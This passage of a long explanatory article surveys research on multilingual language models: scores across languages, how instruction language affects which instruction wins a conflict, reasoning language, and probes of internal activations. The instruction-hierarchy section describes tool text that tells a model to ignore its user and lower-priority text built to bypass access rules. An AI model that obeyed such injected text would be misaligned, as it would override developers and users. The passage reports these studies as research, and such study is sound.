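| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Claude Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score is 87.0% of its English score, so if it answered 80 of 100 questions correctly in English, it would answer about 70 correctly in Yoruba. Claude Fable 5.2 would go from 80 to about 79. The gap between the models is small in Spanish and grows as the language becomes less well resourced, so a developer who chooses a cheaper model gives up more accuracy for Yoruba speakers than for Spanish speakers. Very small differences mean little, because Anthropic left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score.

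These scores still measure the whole exchange, including reasoning at the highest effort setting, and Anthropic does not state the language of the instructions. Fable 5.2 loses so little in Yoruba overall that the instruction language probably lowers its score on this test very little, unless a gain elsewhere offsets the loss. Haiku's larger loss could include a larger effect from the instruction language.

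Global-MMLU also extends an exam first written in English. High scores on it show that a model can use much the same knowledge in Swahili as in English. They are weaker evidence that it can answer the questions a Swahili speaker would ask about life at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored eight points lower on questions of that kind when the text was switched to English.

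## Which language prevails when two instructions conflict

Suppose a system prompt in German forbids commas, and a user writing in English asks for at least three. The developer's instruction should win, regardless of language. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested conflicts like this on 13 models and found that the languages often affect the outcome. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, English instructions held up better when contradicted than instructions in any other language, by 11 percentage points. Changing the prompt's language moved average accuracy by less than one point in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 system prompts, but that experiment did not test conflicts between instructions from different sources.

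### A test with 36 pairs of languages

AI companies rank the sources of instructions in what they call an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank text from tools, such as a web page or file that the model has opened. Text from tools ranks last because anyone can write a web page and include an instruction for the model to ignore its user.

The benchmark, XIH-Bench, covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user, the system prompt and a tool, and the user and a tool. Each of the two instructions can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese. This gives 36 ordered pairs, counting German over English separately from English over German. Six of the pairs use the same language for both instructions.

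There are four kinds of conflict. In the formatting tasks, the instructions specify incompatible formats, such as three bullet points and five numbered points. In the translation tasks, the higher-priority instruction is to translate a passage into Korean, while the lower-priority one is to answer a question about it. The persona tasks assign two different characters, and another model judges which one the reply resembles. The access-control tasks test whether the model follows a rule restricting access when lower-priority text is designed to bypass it.

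Moon and colleagues used 100 items for each combination of three settings and 36 pairs, both with and without the conflict. This makes 21,600 instances for each kind of conflict except access control, which has 14,094 because its version without a conflict has no second instruction to translate. The total is 78,894.

### What the compliance rate measures

The hierarchy compliance rate is the model's score with the conflict divided by its score without it. When an English system prompt met a contradictory German instruction in a tool's output, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.4%, compared with 97.8% when there was no conflict:

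81.4 / 97.8 = 83.2%

With the languages swapped, the rate was 57.2 / 96.6 = 59.2%. The model did almost equally well with the two system prompts when nothing contradicted them, so nearly all of the 24-point difference comes from the conflict.

The division removes differences in basic ability. If a model is bad at formatting text when the instruction is in Hindi, both scores fall and the rate may stay the same. But it also hides how good the model was to begin with. When a German request from the user conflicted with a French instruction from a tool, the small Llama-3.2-3B had a rate of 95.4% and GPT-5 had 100.4%, but Llama completed the task 46.9% of the time and GPT-5 99.0%.

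The rate can rank two languages in the wrong order for a developer choosing between them. When system prompts conflicted with English tool output, Claude Sonnet had a higher rate with Hindi prompts (61.1%) than with Spanish ones (58.7%), but its actual score was higher with Spanish (57.3% against 52.0%). Hindi had the higher rate only because the model had scored lower in Hindi without the conflict.

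A low rate of following the system prompt is not always a fault. If the system prompt asks for three bullet points and the user wants five numbered ones, many developers would be happy for the user to get five. Claude Sonnet followed the system prompt at rates of 19% to 50% when a user contradicted it, and followed the user at rates of 84% to 94% when a tool contradicted the user. Part of that gap may come from training that lets users adjust things like format and persona.

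### Language as a source of authority

For each language, Moon and colleagues averaged the rates separately for conflicts where the higher-priority instruction was in that language and conflicts where the lower-priority one was. A low figure in the table's third column means that lower-priority instructions in that language were hard to override.

| Model | Strongest in the higher position | Hardest to override in the lower position | Easiest to override in the lower position |
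|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | German, 98.4% | Hindi, 96.6% | French, 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | English, 71.0% | English, 57.8% | German, 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | English, 55.5% | Chinese, 42.8% | Hindi, 54.4% |
| Mistral-Small | German, 40.6% | English, 31.7% | Hindi, 46.0% |
| Ministral-14B | Chinese, 37.3% | Chinese, 26.7% | Hindi, 36.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Chinese, 25.2% | English, 18.7% | Hindi, 27.5% |

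English was the most effective language for the higher-priority instruction in seven of the 13 models, and the hardest to override as the lower-priority instruction in eight. Hindi was the easiest to override in six. Across all models and settings, the higher-priority instruction prevailed about 61% of the time when it was in English and the lower-priority one was in Hindi, and about 51% of the time when the languages were swapped. A developer therefore benefits from writing the system prompt in a language the model follows readily, but a conflicting user message or web page in such a language is also more likely to override the system prompt.

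The choice of model matters far more than the choice of language. GPT-5's averages stayed above 95% in every language and in both positions, although its rate fell to 88.8% when a Spanish user message contradicted a Chinese system prompt. Qwen3-30B averaged about 21%.

For Claude Sonnet, English had an advantage only in system prompts. English system prompts prevailed over tool instructions at an average rate of 80.5%, compared with 62.8% for the next best language, and over user instructions at 40.5%, compared with 28.2%. When the higher-priority instruction came from the user, English did no better than German (92.0% and 93.2%). If the model just understood English better, the advantage should have appeared there too, unless rates above 90% left too little room for it. Perhaps most of the system prompts in its training were in English, but Moon and colleagues did not test that.

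Their own explanation is that models give extra authority to the languages they specialise in, citing Chinese in Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and German, Spanish and French in Mistral-Small, from the French company Mistral. The detailed results support only part of this. For Qwen3-30B, Chinese was clearly the strongest language in the higher position. In the lower position, it was harder to override than the average of the other five languages only because that average includes Hindi. English and Spanish were both harder to override than Chinese. Including Hindi has the same effect on the comparison for Mistral-Small.

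Ministral-14B and Ministral-8B, two smaller Mistral models, are a bigger problem for this explanation. In both, Chinese was the strongest language in the higher position and the hardest to override in the lower one. Specialisation should have produced that pattern for European languages instead. *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) found something similar in Mistral Medium 3.1. Mason translated the system prompt of the programming tool Claude Code into three languages, kept the users' messages in English, and scored how well four models followed 22 of its instructions. Mistral Medium scored 0.82 with the Mandarin version, 0.75 with the French one and 0.73 with the English one. The other three models did best with the English version.

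Mason suspects that the force of a command differs between languages. One instruction told the model not to use certain tools in a routine for saving code. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it every time in English and never in Mandarin. When Mason rewrote the command as a list of what was disabled and what was required, Haiku followed it every time in Mandarin as well, and the variance between languages across the four models fell by 81%. The result comes from a single instruction and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

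The same thing could have happened in XIH-Bench, where GPT-5.2 translated most of the prompts and people then reviewed them. If a command came out slightly milder in Hindi, a model might follow it when it stood alone but not when another instruction contradicted it, and dividing the scores would not remove that effect. Several independently written versions of each instruction in every language would help separate the effect of the language from that of the wording.

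### Why two languages are easier to keep apart than one

Models resolved conflicts better when the two instructions were in different languages than when they were in the same one. The compliance rate was higher for mixed-language pairs in 12 of the 13 models, and 3.0 points higher on average across all 13. The exception was GPT-5, which had little room to improve. The strength of particular languages doesn't easily explain this, because every language appears equally often in each position in both kinds of pair.

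Moon and colleagues suggest that a change of language helps a model distinguish the two sources. A model may blend two German instructions, while a German instruction and a Hindi one may produce more distinct activations. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured only the models' replies.

The effect was about 6 points when a tool contradicted the user, but between 1 and 2 points in the two settings with a system prompt. After adjusting for language, model and setting, Moon and colleagues found a benefit of 4.1 points for format conflicts and 3.1 for translation, but none for personas. A general improvement in telling sources apart would probably have helped with personas too.

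A visible change of script is unlikely to be the main cause. English and Hindi both use different scripts from Chinese, but pairing either with Chinese showed the smallest benefit, at 2.2 points. Another possible cause is that safety training has taught models to distrust text that suddenly switches language, because attackers use such switches. No one has tested this on XIH-Bench.

Boundaries between instructions also affect which one wins, though not always in the way the hierarchy requires. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they presented it to 14 open models. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. Putting the lines in separate messages cut that share by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in the Qwen 3 models the later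 message then usually won, regardless of rank.

A more direct test of the hypothesis would use clear labels or dividers to separate conflicting instructions written in the same language. If this raised compliance as much as using a second language does, and adding a second language then raised it no further, separation would be the likely cause.

### Tests with a single instruction

Most multilingual tests of instruction-following do not include conflicting instructions. Many build on IFEval, an English benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages and tested more than 20 models, mostly from 2024. Accuracy was 75–85% in high-resource languages such as German and Chinese, and 50–60% in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Nepali.

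Part of such a gap can come from poor translation. For example, an instruction to write in capitals makes no sense in Chinese, which has no capital letters. Zeng and colleagues found that plain machine translation understated accuracy by 7–22% compared with versions that people had adapted. *IndicIFEval* (2026) addresses this by combining translated instructions with ones based on local material. It has about 800 human-checked examples in each of 14 Indic languages.

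Model rankings can also change with the language. In *M-IFEval* (2025), GPT-4o led on the English test, but OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet scored higher on a version in French, Japanese and Spanish.

These benchmarks measure roughly the score without a conflict, which XIH-Bench uses as its denominator. A good result on them is weak evidence of how a model handles conflicts, as Claude Sonnet's 97.8% and 96.6% in the earlier example show. The small effect of instruction language that Zhan and colleagues found is also weak evidence, because their tasks contained no competing instruction.

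### Newer models

The models in XIH-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and training has since improved how some models handle conflicts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-mini on conflicting instructions and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In XIH-Bench, which tested GPT-5-mini before this training, its compliance varied by 7.6 points with the language of the higher-priority instruction, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-5. As compliance approaches 100%, the choice of language can make less difference to it.

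In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) trained two newer open models on 9,544 conflicts in English, such as one between a system prompt's instruction to put the user's message inside tags and the user's request to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. On parts of XIH-Bench and three other benchmarks, the average compliance rate rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B.

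The gains extended to the six-language tests. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was told to translate a French text that contained a question into Korean. Before training, it answered the question, but afterwards it translated the question along with the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues averaged the XIH-Bench results over all 36 language pairs, so their figures don't show whether English kept its advantage.

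Larger and newer models do not reliably avoid the problem. Laddha and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 models with up to 122 billion weights, and when a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every model followed the later instructions most of the time.

Users and developers may not notice this, because models seldom mention a conflict. Laddha and colleagues found signs of a warning or hedge in at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), five small and mid-sized models, when asked directly, often recognised that two personas were incompatible, but they rarely said so while doing the task. Those tests were only in English, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to point out a conflict when the instructions are in different languages.

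## The language in which a model reasons

A model given a system prompt in Thai may still reason in English before it answers. Developers can change the reasoning language separately from the prompt language. Reasoning in English usually gives the most accurate answers, although training can shrink its lead to a few points. It also tends to give less varied answers.

### Instructions, opening phrases and training

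The simplest way to set the reasoning language is to give an instruction such as "Think in the same language as the prompt." A stronger method is to supply the first words of the reasoning in the target language. The model continues from this text, so it usually stays in that language. A third method is to train the model to reason in the target language.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The opening phrase was a translation of "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:", which the model often writes anyway. The table gives averages over languages other than English.

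| Method | Competition mathematics: reasoning in the question's language | Competition mathematics: accuracy | Open-ended writing: reasoning in the question's language | Open-ended writing: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 39.8% | 15.2% | 79.9 |
| Instruction | 0.2% | 40.3% | 29.4% | 81.5 |
| Opening phrase | 87.6% | 27.6% | 93.3% | 67.7 |

The instruction did not change the reasoning language in mathematics and changed it only modestly in writing. The opening phrase did change it, but scores fell by about 12 points on both tasks. The phrase itself could explain the loss in writing, because adding it to English questions cut the score from 90.8 to 57.3 even though the model reasoned in English either way. In mathematics, the change of language is the more likely cause, because adding the phrase to English problems lowered the score by less than one point.

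Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, had already found a similar trade-off in 11 languages. They tested a 32-billion-weight model, trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they told it to reason in French, it nearly always reasoned in English. Across all the languages, supplying the opening phrase of the model's reasoning raised the share of reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

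### English and local reasoning in Southeast Asia

In *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. They class Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource, and Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese as low-resource. Each language has 250 school mathematics problems and 735 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

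The experiment compared two prompts, leaving each problem in the local language. One prompt was in English and told the model to reason in English, and the other was in the local language and told the model to reason in that language. Models did as well or better with the English prompt in both mathematics and science. The advantage was larger in low-resource languages, and larger in science than in mathematics. Gemma 3 12B and SEA-LION v4, a model adapted for the region, both did better in science with the English prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results changed least between prompts, and its mathematics scores were nearly identical.

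In the benchmark's main test, the prompt asked for reasoning in the language of the problem. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on that test for English and for the two groups of languages. These scores suggest how much room each model had to improve.

| Model | English: mathematics | English: science | High-resource: mathematics | High-resource: science | Low-resource: mathematics | Low-resource: science |
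|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 86.5 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 84.9 | 96.4 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.5 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 85.3 | 93.3 | 84.5 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0 | 78.1 | 92.7 | 76.2 | 83.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.8 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 63.6 |

Reasoning in English could raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on mathematics problems in low-resource languages by only about 3 points, but Gemma's by more than 15, if each model's score on English problems is a rough ceiling for its score in other languages. The choice of reasoning language therefore probably matters little for the strongest models on tests like these.

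The two prompts differed in instruction language as well as reasoning language, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning language. The main test's prompt was in English but asked for reasoning in the local language, so comparing its scores with those for the English reasoning prompt would have kept the instruction language fixed. Han and colleagues also don't report checking which language the models reasoned in. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons privately before it writes its visible reply, so the prompts may have changed only the steps it showed.

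Reasoning in English also doesn't help a model that has misread the question. The word "lawas" means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, a related language. Han and colleagues found failed attempts at Ilocano mathematics problems in which the model had started reasoning about health.

*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests question answering from German documents. Matching the reasoning language to the documents helped, but forcing the model to reason in German was still no better than leaving it to reason in English as usual. German reasoning might have been expected to do better, because the model had to work through a lot of German text. In one example, English reasoning dropped the umlaut from the name of a river, the Südask, and German reasoning kept it.

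### How far training can close the gap

Instructions and opening phrases push a model away from what it learned to do, so they may understate how well it could reason in languages other than English. For a fairer comparison, Mofakhami and colleagues trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-weight model on the same material, one to reason in English and the other to reason in the language of the question. The second version used the question's language at least 93% of the time on every benchmark.

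Outside English, the second version was at most 3 points less accurate on five of six benchmarks, and its writing score was slightly higher, at 85.8 against 85.3. On the sixth, competition mathematics, it scored 11.1% against 18.6%. Mofakhami and colleagues had used other models to translate its training examples from English, and translation errors in long mathematical arguments may explain some of that loss.

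In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good attempts. They trained nine open models of up to 8 billion weights, in 11 languages. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus another 0.5 if the reasoning was in the desired language, which was English in some runs and the language of the problem in others.

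After training, models scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average when they reasoned in English, depending on the model. The gap was small in French, Chinese, Japanese and German, and larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. For some combinations of model and language, it was much larger. On easy mathematics questions in Spanish, Thai and Swahili, Gemma 3 1B scored more than 10 points higher when it reasoned in English.

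The averages probably make local reasoning look better than it would across all the languages. Dobler and colleagues left out languages that a model used in fewer than 2.5% of its initial attempts, because a reward for reasoning in Swahili, for example, has no effect if the model never does so. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already had further training, only Chinese qualified.

Training can also hurt performance more than the choice of reasoning language does. Those Qwen3 models lost 12 to 16 points on hard mathematics, averaged over the training languages, even when the reward favoured English reasoning. Training on English problems mostly avoided the loss.

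In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) studied only Japanese. Jinnai took a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text and rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. The resulting model used Japanese in its reasoning on every test, even when the question was in English. The extra Japanese text seems to have been essential, because without it only 6 of 192 pieces of reasoning contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps.

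The Japanese-reasoning model was competitive with models that reasoned in English on most English-language tests, but it did worse on Japanese versions of a science test and a mathematics test. It also did worse than its starting model on a test of everyday morality in Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and one of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). Jinnai's training material was mostly mathematics, code and logic, which may explain the decline. Even so, reasoning in Japanese evidently doesn't automatically make a model better at Japanese culture.

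The evidence on token use is much more limited. Jinnai compares the models' reasoning on one biology question that both answered correctly, which took 1,646 characters in Japanese and 11,963 in English. But a Japanese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter. The training had also penalised replies longer than 4,096 tokens, so the short reasoning may reflect that penalty more than the language. Most of the tests stopped every model at 4,096 tokens, which could have hurt the wordier English reasoning and made the Japanese model look more competitive.

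### Choices and variety

Reasoning language can also matter for the many requests that have no correct answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a fictional country in a war game. The country was already winning, and its opponent could not retaliate. A nuclear strike would only remove the last uncertainty about victory. Touchent varied the prompt language and the reasoning language independently and ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often the model chose to launch.

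| Prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Switching the reasoning to Japanese cut launches by 56 percentage points with the English prompt and 73 with the Japanese one. Switching the prompt had a smaller effect, 13 or 30 points depending on the reasoning language. The English prompt described the game in the same words both times, so a poor translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%.

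The result may not generalise far. Without instructions about reasoning, Claude launched in only 40% of English runs, so telling it to write out its analysis in English had nearly as large an effect as changing the language. In Touchent's main test, which varied only the language of the prompt, five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

Reasoning language also affects how varied a model's answers are. This matters to someone who asks for 15 names for a café and doesn't want the same name 15 times. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used opening phrases to make four models reason in 15 languages, then a second phrase to bring the final answer back into English. They put 100 open-ended questions to each model 15 times per reasoning language. A classifier then grouped answers that amounted to the same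 thing. If M answers fall into C groups, the measure is

Distinct Score = C / M

When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, it gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15, a score of 28.6%. The other 14 languages averaged 36.0%, or 5.4 answers, and Hebrew scored highest at 41.3%, or 6.2. Reasoning once in each of the 15 languages gave 43.7%, or 6.6. Depending on which of the four models was used, reasoning in another language instead of English raised the score by an average of 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, while ratings of the answers' quality fell by 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100. On a second set of questions, the score rose by 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

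Xu and Zhang found that models gave more varied answers when they reasoned in languages whose activations were further from those for English. One possible reason is that models are less fluent in those languages and their reasoning is less focused. The DeepSeek model gave its most varied answers when it reasoned in Tagalog, but their quality fell from 95.8 to 90.7, which fits that explanation. The Qwen models showed no such pattern.

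Users can also ask for more variety. Xu and Zhang measured how evenly answers to survey questions about values spread over the available options, on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking for novel answers raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.0 to 52.7, and mixing reasoning languages raised it to 59.0. For Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers produced a higher score than mixing languages (53.4 against 50.4). Someone who needs one correct answer therefore has reason to prefer English reasoning, while someone collecting ideas could try several languages or ask for different ideas.

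### Answers that form before the reasoning is complete

The reasoning language should matter less if the model can already answer before it has written much. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether models can do so on mathematics problems in 11 languages. They had three models, of the kind Qi and colleagues used, reason in the language of each problem. They then kept only the first part of the reasoning and asked the model for its answer. On school problems in English, French and Chinese, the largest model was right about 20% of the time with no written reasoning.

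A correct answer at the halfway point means little if the model has already written it down. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated a latent reasoning score, which gives less credit in such cases:

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning kept, a(r) is the share of problems the model solved with that much reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those problems whose answer had already appeared in the text. If a model solved 60% of the problems at some value of r and had already written the answer in a third of those, that value would contribute 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4.

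On school mathematics, the largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On AIME problems, it scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. For an easy problem in a high-resource language, the model can often reach the answer without most of the written steps, so writing them in another language shouldn't lower accuracy much. On a hard problem it seems to need those steps, so writing them less well in Swahili would lower accuracy more. This fits the results from Qi and colleagues and from Mofakhami and colleagues, where the clearest losses were in competition mathematics.

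A low score doesn't always mean that the model needed all of its written reasoning. Nemotron-32B, another reasoning model, scored only 0.11 on English school problems, although it solved most of them early. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept checking it. The score also can't be high when a model solves few problems, as on AIME.

Some early answers may have come from memory, since the models could have seen the school problems during training. Liu and colleagues took problems that the models had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each. In ten attempts at each changed problem, the largest model gave the old answer at least once for 27% to 47% of the problems, depending on the language. About a tenth of the changes left the correct answer the same, so these figures somewhat overstate the role of memory.

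## Whether multilingual models work in English internally

When a model solves a problem before writing out any reasoning, it does the work in its activations. A popular claim is that models think in English at this stage and translate at the end. Much of the evidence goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which examined Meta's Llama-2 models. About 90% of their training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese.

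Wendler and colleagues gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur". The final layer correctly ranked 花, the Chinese word for flower, first. But middle layers ranked "flower" higher, although the prompt contained no English.

### The logit lens

They saw this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer earlier than usual. The output layer holds a learned vector uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that vector by the residual stream h, number by number, and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

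zₜ = uₜ · h

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Normally the model does this only after the last layer. But h has the same length at every layer, so the same calculation works on the vector from layer 20 or 50. The result is roughly the word the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Wendler and colleagues used 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, and tracked the probability of both versions through the layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither version was noticeably probable in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese only in the last ten. The English version also became probable first when the models filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When they only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

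In Wendler and colleagues' view, the middle layers of Llama-2 work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. They did not conclude that it translates into English. They measured how closely the residual stream lines up with the output layer's token vectors, on a scale where an average token scores 100%. The residual stream scored only around 20% until about layer 70, which means much of the vector has no bearing on the next word before then. The logit lens can't detect what that part contains, which could include the instruction to answer in Chinese.

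Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the language of the prompt and reply. For sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the logit lens showed that words carrying meaning first appeared in a form close to English. Steering vectors computed from English text also worked better than vectors computed from text in the language of the conversation. The steering result is stronger evidence than the logit lens result because it comes from changing the model's behaviour. But English examples may simply produce a cleaner vector in a model that knows English best.

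### Three probes on the same activations

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested whether the answer depends on the probe by applying three probes to the same activations in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

One was the ordinary, or raw, logit lens. Another was the tuned lens, which allows for the possibility that middle layers arrange information differently from the last one. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b to turn that layer's activation into a prediction of the final one. They then apply the output layer to the prediction:

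zₜ = uₜ · (Ah + b)

The remaining probe does not use words at all. Bayazit and colleagues ran up to 100 prompts in each language through a model and recorded the activations at every layer. They described each language's cluster of activations by its centre and spread. If Nₗ(h) measures how typical activation h is of the cluster for language l, the probability that the probe assigns to that language is

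q(l) = Nₗ(h) / Σₖ Nₖ(h)

The main comparison used 882 test questions in ten languages, none of them English. For the two lenses, the researchers generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and used a program to identify their language. In the later layers, the raw lens gave English far more probability than the tuned lens and the cluster probe did, and those two favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the cluster probe was especially clear in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

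An imagined activation with only three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the prompt is in Chinese, the next word should be 花, and the activation at a middle layer is

h = (4, 1, 3)

The first number encodes the idea of a flower. The second favours English words when positive and Chinese words when negative. The third marks the text as Chinese, but the output layer does not use it. The output layer's vector for "flower" is (1, 1, 0) and its vector for 花 is (1, −1, 0). For simplicity, the vocabulary contains only these two words.

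| Probe | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | "flower": 4 + 1 = 5; 花: 4 − 1 = 3 | English, 88% |
| Tuned lens | Second number becomes 1 − 3 = −2; "flower": 4 − 2 = 2; 花: 4 + 2 = 6 | Chinese, 98% |
| Cluster probe | Third number is close to 3 in Chinese text and −3 in English text | Chinese, nearly 100% |

The tuned lens subtracts the third number from the second because activations with that mark usually led to Chinese words during its training. All three probes are working correctly. The raw lens gives the word the output layer would produce from the current activations, the tuned lens gives the word the model will probably output, and the cluster probe gives the language whose text produces similar activations.

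The tuned lens can't refute the claim about English, because it is trained to predict the model's final output and would favour Chinese even if the model did take a detour through English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason. The cluster probe may be responding to the script of the prompt or to how the tokenizer splits it. Its results were similar for science and humanities questions, which makes the topic an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the script.

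The English signal also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues used the raw lens on translation tasks between languages other than English. Llama-2-7B often kept a fairly high probability on the English word through the layers. The signal was weaker in Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual, and weaker still in the newer Apertus-8B, where the probability of the target-language word also rose earlier. The English signal was weaker in the models with greater multilingual ability. On a multilingual test of regional knowledge, Llama-2-7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%.

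Since the probe was the same each time, this suggests that Llama-2's English came largely from its training and is not a general feature of language models. But the three models also differ in other ways, and Bayazit and colleagues found that multilingual ability alone did not predict the pattern across layers. When the cluster probe assigned an Apertus activation to a language other than the prompt's, that language was nearly always another non-English one, so a weaker English signal doesn't necessarily mean a neutral representation.

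### Copying activations between prompts

All three probes only read activations, so in the imagined example they can't show whether later layers use the second number, the third or neither.

Activation patching can test this by running a model on two prompts and copying an activation from one run into the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the run on the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

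| Layer of the copied activation | What the model then favoured |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. By layer 12, that position evidently encoded Italian as the output language but did not yet encode the concept "book". When Dumas and colleagues instead replaced the activations at the word for "lemon" with those from the word for "book", the model still answered in Chinese but gave the word for "book".

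This still leaves open whether Llama-2 has one representation of a book or a separate one for each language, each with its own route to Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for a word from five prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. If each language had its own representation, the average should work poorly. Instead, it made the correct Chinese word more likely than an activation from a single prompt did. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. Five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B, showed the same pattern of improvement.

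This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation, but not that the representation is neutral. If Llama-2 turned every word for "book" into something like the English one, the five activations would still agree and their average would still work. The experiment also used very simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A model's representation of its own assistant character is even less like a simple noun.

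In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found better evidence that English has a special role. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful translation of a different sentence.

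When the successful prompt asked for English, copying its activation at layer 16 of 34 made the model switch to English. The output's similarity to the correct English translation rose by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was the same whether the activation came from the same sentence or a different one, so the activation supplied the language and almost no content.

Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying in an activation from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. When the activation came from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

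Switches to languages other than English mostly began at layers 22 to 24 and were less common than switches to English. English replaced the intended language in 68% to 94% of outputs, while Chinese replaced Khmer in at most 44% and Russian replaced Ukrainian in only 8%. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B too, English came first, then content, then other languages.

Qian and Scherrer call English the default, but the activations behind their layer 16 result came from prompts that asked for English. That result alone shows that a request for English takes effect earlier and more reliably than a request for most other languages, not that every prompt passes through English. Whether the language or the concept comes first also seems to depend on the task. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, Italian came before the concept, but they mention a study of factual questions that found the reverse.

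### One question in three languages

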